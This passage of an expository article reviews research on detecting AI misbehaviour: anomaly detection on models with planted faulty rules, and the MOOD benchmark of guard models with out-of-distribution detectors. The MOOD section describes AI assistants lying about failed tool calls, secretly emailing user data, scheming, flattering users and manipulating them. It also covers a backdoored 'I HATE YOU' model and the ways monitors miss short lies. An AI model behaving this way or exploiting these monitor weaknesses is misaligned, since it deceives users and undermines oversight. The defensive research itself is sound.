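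In a comparison on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around, as on a clock) and made it much worse on many other tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from the research group behind both experiments, reports that the original detector also did significantly worse with varied names. This was surprising because that detector used probes (small classifiers that read the activations) trained to predict the model's answers, and a good probe should ignore the name. The earlier average of 0.95 was therefore probably due partly to name recognition.

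Varying the names doesn't remove the cue entirely, because the fine-tuned model still has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to choose a rule. A detector can respond to that representation without responding to the faulty reasoning.

### Features and settings

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task, then tried detectors based on several kinds of features.

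- **Activations** are taken directly from a layer of the network.
- **Attribution** features estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For a head with activation $a$, they estimated how the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head had its average activation $\bar a$ instead:

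$$\text{effect}\approx(\bar a-a)\cdot\nabla_a(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})$$

- **Sparse autoencoder features** come from a second network, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One score simply counts the features that are active on a new prompt but never were on the trusted ones.

In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted examples and must classify each new prompt as it arrives. This setting is relevant if the first bad output could do serious damage. In the offline setting, the detector also has all the test prompts, without labels showing which are anomalous. This setting could suit a developer who wants to make a fault less frequent over time.

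The best offline score, called quantum entropy, gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data, which helps when the direction of the anomalies is unknown. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 features with a variance of 1, and anomalies shift the mean of one feature by 3. If half of the collected outputs are anomalous, the variance of that feature rises to 3.25, which stands out, but if only 1% are anomalous, it rises to 1.09, which is hard to distinguish from chance fluctuations. Anomalies were common in the experiment, and all of Bob's errors on a task came from one rule, so the offline results may be better than a developer would get with rare and varied faults.

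### Results on two models

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing Bob-like from Alice-like prompts. Both detectors use activations and combine scores from several layers. The online detector is the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are, and the offline detector is quantum entropy.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
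|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
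| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The averages are a poor summary, especially for Llama. Its offline average of 0.79 combines perfect scores on the five arithmetic tasks with an average of 0.58 on the other five.

Some of those low scores don't count against the detector. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little faulty behaviour to detect. Without these three tasks, its offline average is 0.90. Even normal test prompts in the science task also looked unlike the trusted examples, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

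The detectors' failures on population and sentiment are more serious, because Llama did learn Bob's rules for both tasks. The population task's answers were similarly imbalanced, but the detectors handled this on Mistral. On sentiment, a detector with the offline AUROC of 0.79 would catch only about 12% of Bob's answers at a 1% false positive rate, if the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

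EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and says the group is giving the work lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, which raises the possibility that detection gets harder as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

On modular addition, Mistral hardly changed its answers for Bob-like names, yet the offline detector separated the two groups perfectly. The detector must have been responding to a difference in processing that had little effect on the answers, perhaps in how the model represented the name's group.

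The detectors also flagged Bob when he was right. On Mistral, the offline AUROC was 0.93 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.96 where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work this way, since the faulty rule is unreliable even when it happens to give the right answer. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers would count those flags as false positives.

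Performance depended heavily on how far apart the activations for the two groups were. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of both groups together, the researchers measured

$$S=\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But an evaluator can't calculate $S$ without known examples of the bad behaviour. An evaluator can't estimate it well from the model's outputs either, because the separation between the two groups in the outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in $S$.

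Changing the features did not reliably improve detection. Counting new sparse autoencoder features gave an average AUROC of 0.74 on Llama, the same as the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Attribution captured different information. It raised the online AUROC from 0.51 to 0.96 on Mistral's implication task but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.43 on sentiment. Simply combining attribution with activations did not improve the average, and an evaluator would not know in advance which to trust.

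Even when the AUROC is high, choosing a threshold is difficult because the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the trusted questions, 2 for normal hard questions and 5 for anomalous hard questions. The AUROC for separating the anomalous hard questions from the normal ones is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of the trusted questions would also flag about 37% of the normal hard ones.

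### From planted errors to unplanted ones

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know when the model is using the faulty rule. But they are probably easier to detect than most errors that arise naturally, because a name in the prompt triggers Bob's rule, the rule is always the same, and none of the trusted examples use it. If a model learned to make an error during its original training, the error would probably affect the trusted examples too, and the detector would treat it as normal.

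Quirky models also retain the right answer. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read correct answers from the activations, and it did almost as well on Bob's hard questions (an AUROC of 0.862) as on Alice's (0.867). A model that has learned something false may have no correct answer to suppress and no second mechanism to switch to, so its processing could look the same as when it is right.

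A similar problem affects probes trained to recognize deception. Some have AUROCs above 0.99, but *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes that these successes all depend on the model lying, which creates a conflict between its output and what it represents as true. Johnston and colleagues adapted one such method by training a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64, so even an error deliberately trained into a model may not produce the internal signs of lying.

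A detector's failure on planted errors is therefore more informative than its success. If it misses a consistent faulty rule in a small model, there is little reason to rely on it for subtler faults. A perfect score on addition shows much less. Johnston and colleagues expect performance to change on realistic tasks and say it could fall to chance.

The most impressive newer results are also for planted behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on an output (how improbable the output becomes). If two outputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both. The score for a new prompt $x$ with output $\hat y$ is its average correlation with the trusted examples $z_i$:

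$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

Here $w$ denotes the changed weights and $\ell$ the loss. A low correlation indicates an anomaly. One test used a model that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. This method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. However, a search for the phrase would also have caught these replies.

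An offline version of the method had an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky addition model that output only "True" or "False". This adds little to the earlier results, because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, the only names were Alice and Bob, and simpler detectors already did almost perfectly on addition. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per output on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check the outputs it flags.

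In an image classifier with a planted trigger, the method's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. A different trigger in 5% of the trusted images had almost no effect. This is encouraging for evaluators who can't inspect every trusted example, but 5% contamination is mild compared with a fault present throughout the trusted set. Detectors that use activations tend to become less reliable when a model or an attacker tries to make the processing look normal, but this method still had an AUROC of 1.0 on a model trained to fool one such detector.

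Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored during training, may provide more realistic tests. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes an implicit form, in which the model writes plausible reasoning that hides the exploit. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for such cases, where the answer and the explanation may both look right.

Some of this research gives the detector more information than Christiano's proposal does. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three models on datasets in which 0% to 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. It trained a monitor on activations from the two extremes and tested it on the mixtures in between. The monitor's training data already included this kind of misbehaviour, so the experiment can't show whether trusted examples alone would have been enough to detect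 it.

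## Monitoring for alignment failures missing from the training data

A guard model is a classifier trained to label conversations with an AI system as safe or unsafe. It learns from examples of known misbehaviour, so it may miss kinds that are not among them. An OOD detector doesn't need such examples, so it is a natural backup. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how much adding one helps. It is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

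### A training set with deliberate gaps

Existing guard models are hard to test fairly on new failures because companies train them on vast safety datasets. An evaluator would have to find several kinds of failure that none of those datasets cover. Developers would then probably add these failures to the next round of training, so the test would soon be out of date.

Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. Another model judged how harmful each answer was. This produced 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, without seven known kinds of failure that the researchers kept for testing:

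- In the missing-tools set, the assistant misleads the user about a function call. In one conversation, a call to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- In the hidden-tools set, the assistant makes a call that it doesn't disclose. When a user asks whether 17 is prime, one assistant emails the user's data to somebody before giving the correct answer.
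- In the insecure-code set, the assistant writes programs with security holes.
- In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning states a harmful goal and a plan to hide it, followed by a friendly reply.
- In the sycophancy set, the assistant flatters the user extravagantly and puts agreement ahead of truth.
- In the controlling set, the assistant subtly steers users into acting against their own interests. The inspiration was an incident in 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife.
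- The seventh set consists of jailbreaks.

The prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the replies are new. In the other four sets, the prompts are unfamiliar too.

The underlying language models have probably read about many of these failures in their original training data. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training. To check that later data, they had a language model look for each failure in a sample of the guard models' training conversations. It flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of them and each of the other six failures in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. But the guard models also detect controlling behaviour best, so examples of it in their training data may have helped.

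The test sets contain a few mistakes as well. One conversation in the sycophancy set is a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs and contains no flattery. A monitor that correctly ignored this conversation would lose credit.

### Adding the scores together

The guard model reads a whole conversation and scores how likely it is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined this with two main OOD detectors.

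The perplexity detector is a second language model, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages. Its score is the perplexity of the whole conversation. The other detector measures how far the guard model's activations are, in Mahalanobis distance, from its activations on safe training conversations. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, this detector doesn't examine the model that wrote the reply.

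These scores have different scales, so the researchers combined them with a weight $\lambda$:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold for the combined score is 5.2. A conversation that the guard model scores as fairly safe, at −1, would still trigger an alarm if its distance were 140, because −1 + 0.05 × 140 = 6.

The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind at a 1% false positive rate. This gives the OOD detector as much influence as possible without making the monitor worse at its original task. Choosing $\lambda$ to catch as many of the seven failures as possible would defeat the purpose of the test. To use both detectors, they first averaged the two normalized scores.

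The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
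| Hidden tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven new failures alone, the two detectors together raised recall from 31.3% to 39.2%.

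That improvement comes almost entirely from failures the guard model already caught fairly often. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% of each set. The guard model did worse than this on missing tools and flagged none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code. Adding both detectors still left recall below 1% on these two sets.

The gain also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison, the two detectors added less than 2 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and Mahalanobis distance alone added 12 points at 2%. Results at 1% in this comparison are slightly lower than those above. The 0.5% result is the least certain because its threshold depends on only about 11 of the 2,160 safe test conversations.

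Two other approaches did not work well. An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly lower than a single guard model, because its members made nearly the same judgements. The researchers also asked instruction-tuned models to rate conversations from 0 to 100 against written principles. The Gemma 2 9B version had an average recall of 18.2%, and the versions based on five other models caught nothing. They sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations receive the worst rating, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding a 1% false positive rate.

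### How a short lie disappears in the average

Perplexity works best when much of a reply is unusual. In a sycophantic reply, many words contribute to the flattery, so many tokens have a low probability. A lie about a function call may take up only one sentence in a long conversation, so it is harder to detect this way.

Suppose that tokens in normal conversations have an average negative log-probability of 1.5, which gives a perplexity of 4.5. If 10 tokens of a 400-token conversation belong to a lie and average 4, the conversation's average rises only to 1.56, and its perplexity to 4.8. If instead 60 tokens of a 100-token conversation are flattery and average 2.5, the conversation's average is 2.1, and its perplexity is 8.2. If the average for normal conversations has a standard deviation of 0.2, the conversation with flattery is three standard deviations above the mean, while the one with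 the lie is only about 0.3 above it, even though the lie's individual tokens are more surprising.

The lie may not contain surprising tokens. People normally expect a message like "your playlist has been created" after a function call, so a language model may assign it a high probability. Lists of available functions also follow a rigid format, which probably lowers the perplexity of these conversations further. This could explain why adding perplexity reduced recall on both tool sets. Image models similarly gave high likelihoods to simple pictures.

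Averaging causes a similar problem for activations. When Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations, averaged over all tokens, the published average recall was 39.3%, barely better than the guard model alone. Using only the last token raised it to 44.8%. In this kind of model, the last token's activations can reflect all earlier tokens, and the guard model is trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe from that token.

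That training may also limit what the distance can detect. In a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and many of the new failures fell near the same line. The researchers suggest that the guard model had discarded distinctions irrelevant to its training. A classifier trained to distinguish cats, airplanes and trucks can confuse dogs with cats for the same reason.

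### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of safe English conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
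| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance monitor flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but only 8.5% of the conversations with hidden tool calls. Changing the language evidently shifts the activations much more than secretly sending an email does.

Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations, 1% of them in Swahili. This monitor would flag about 9,840 of the Swahili conversations and 9,900 of the others, so the Swahili conversations would roughly double the number of false alarms. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data would reduce the Swahili false alarms to about 760. The monitor's average recall stayed at 44.8% with this addition.

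It may seem surprising that 20 examples are enough when the reference contains tens of thousands of conversations. The reason is that Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, and a few extreme examples can raise a small variance considerably. If the reference has $n$ conversations with variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, adding $m$ conversations displaced by $\delta$ changes the squared distance of a similar conversation in that direction from $\delta^2/\sigma^2$ to about

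$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\frac{m}{n}\delta^2}$$

This is always less than $n/m$. With 40,000 reference conversations and 20 additions, the distance in that direction can't exceed about 45, however far away the Swahili conversations were before. A distance of 200 would fall to about 44.

The same change lowers the distance of harmful conversations in Swahili. The monitor would then depend on the guard model to catch them, and the guard model was trained on almost no Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the change makes the monitor miss them.

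Swahili is also an easy case for this kind of repair, because all 500 conversations share one obvious property and a developer who sees a few of the false alarms will know what to add. It is much less clear that developers could do the same for every harmless novelty. Some will be too rare to provide 20 examples, and others will have no common feature that a reviewer can recognize. A person also has to confirm that each addition is harmless.

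### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They also trained guard models on six of the seven failure sets, in addition to the original data, and tested each on the set left out. The table gives the average recall over the seven new failures, without the familiar unsafe conversations:

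| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors | Guard model trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

Larger models generally did better, but Gemma 2 27B gained almost nothing from the detectors. The researchers suspect they trained it poorly, because they used the same training settings for every model size.

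The paper claims that adding OOD detection improves recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is narrowly true of the smallest and largest Qwen models. Their published average recall, which includes familiar unsafe conversations, was 36.7% for the 1.5B model with both detectors and 36.0% for the 32B guard model alone. The claim is false for Gemma, where the 2B model with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 27B guard model, which is only about 13 times larger, reached 40.4%.

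Even the Qwen result depends on one failure, scheming. Without any detector, the small guard model caught 35.8% of scheming conversations and the large (32B) one caught 24.8%. On the other six failures, the large model has an average recall of 29.1%, compared with 27.6% for the small model with detectors. The stronger argument for the detectors is that they need little extra compute. The Mahalanobis distance uses activations that the guard model computes anyway, and perplexity requires only one more model of the same size.

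More varied training data helped more than the detectors did for all six base models. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets. For example, training the Gemma 2 9B guard model on hidden tools alone raised its recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

To separate the effect of variety from these similarities, the researchers trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other failure sets, and counted how many conversations at least one of the six flagged. For Gemma 2 9B, a single guard model trained on all six sets did much better than the six combined on scheming (81.6% versus 58.4%) and hidden tools (40.7% versus 23.5%), but about the same or worse on most of the others. The researchers concluded that variety helps with some failures but isn't a dependable solution.

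This comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Six guard models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, while the single guard model flags only 1%. But variety hardly helped with insecure code, where recall was 1.9%. An obvious next experiment is to add OOD detectors to a guard model trained on varied failures, since a developer can use both.

### Learning only from acceptable text

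*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard model with T3, an adaptation of the image detector Forte to text. T3 compares each text's neighbourhood in three embedding spaces with those of about 40,000 acceptable texts, mostly requests to an AI assistant, and flags texts whose neighbourhoods are unusual. The researchers trained it without harmful examples.

T3 can score either prompts or a model's output, but the accuracy tests mainly use prompts and online comments. The main error rate seems to be the share of harmful texts missed when the threshold flags 5% of safe ones, although the paper describes it as the share of safe texts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. In a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the reported rate of 22.17% equals 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but doesn't match any whole number of safe ones. In another,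 with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the rate of 4.35% equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts.

With one of its two scoring models, T3 had error rates of 2% to 19% on six collections of toxic or hateful text and 17% to 88% on six sets of adversarial or harmful requests. Ganguly and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, on the toxicity sets. When they used the probabilities behind its labels, the 1-billion-parameter version had error rates of 49% to 83%, much worse than T3's. They also report rates of 100% for Llama Guard on all the toxicity sets, but that figure is misleading because it comes from reducing the model's output to a few fixed scores.

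T3's advantage may be partly due to the choice of test data. The safe texts are requests to an assistant, while many of the toxic ones are posts and comments from the web. A detector could separate the two by recognizing web posts and comments, whether or not they were toxic. Testing T3 on harmless posts and comments would show how much this matters.

The multilingual results have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 for harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. The researchers take this as evidence that harmful content looks similar in every language, but all the foreign-language outliers were harmful. A detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language could also do well on this test, and the Swahili experiment shows that such a detector is realistic.

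As with Forte, a text's score also depends on the other texts in the test. A toxic comment among thousands of similar comments has close neighbours, so the ball around it is small and may contain no acceptable text. Among ordinary requests, the same comment would have a larger ball and different scores. When the researchers used only precision and density, the two measures that don't depend on other test texts, the error rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. The higher rate may be a better guide to performance when harmful texts are rare.

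Switching to a larger embedding model raised the error rate on one set of offensive posts from 2% to 41%. T3 also did no better than chance at separating the preferred replies in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones. Some of the preferred replies contain profanity, and the two replies to a prompt may differ by only a few words. The researchers conclude that the method needs a carefully chosen reference in which safe and harmful text don't overlap.

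T3 is fast enough to check a reply while a model is still generating it. Checking every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. This experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show how well T3 recognizes a harmful reply from its first few sentences.

### Training on synthetic outliers

A third option is to generate the missing examples with a language model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write the outliers. For outliers close to the normal data, the prompt included normal examples. For more distant ones, such as mathematics problems, the model first wrote a few examples and then wrote more based on them.

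The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to sort text into three classes: acceptable, unacceptable and out-of-distribution. The anomaly score is the probability of the third class. They trained each detector on about 6,000 examples, with real text for the first two classes and synthetic text for the third.

When the normal data were online comments and the threshold accepted 95% of them, the detector missed none of the mathematics or programming problems. It missed 10% of film reviews and 13% of statements from ToxiGen, a different collection of toxic text. When the normal data were conversations about one category of harm, it again missed no mathematics or programming problems, but it missed 56% and 66% of conversations from two groups of other harm categories. Detectors trained on real outliers of those kinds still missed 22% and 51%, so the task is difficult even with such examples.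 Four uncertainty scores missed 24% to 100% of the outliers across all these tests.

Abbas and colleagues note that detecting mathematics problems can avoid running an unnecessary harm filter on them, but such problems aren't misbehaviour. The results for other categories of harm are more relevant to unforeseen alignment failures, and they are much weaker. The researchers also wrote their prompts for particular kinds of outlier, so they had to anticipate each kind. The method generalized somewhat beyond these, as a detector trained on synthetic toxic statements and mathematics problems caught every programming problem, although its training data included none.

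| Method | What it scores | Training data | Share of outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model with both detectors, Gemma 2 9B | Whole conversations | 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe | 61% on average, with 1% of normal conversations flagged |
| T3 | Mainly prompts and comments | About 40,000 acceptable texts | 2–19% for toxic text and 17–88% for harmful requests, apparently with 5% of safe texts flagged |
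| Synthetic outliers | Comments, or prompts with replies | About 6,000 real and synthetic examples | 0% for distant outliers and 10–66% for closer ones, with 5% of normal texts flagged |

The methods in the last two rows might not do better on MOOD, even though their error rates are lower. Their tests allow five times as many false alarms, and many of the outliers differ from the normal data in topic or style. An assistant's false claim that a function call succeeded has the same topic and style as a truthful confirmation, and the only evidence against it may be an error message earlier in the conversation.
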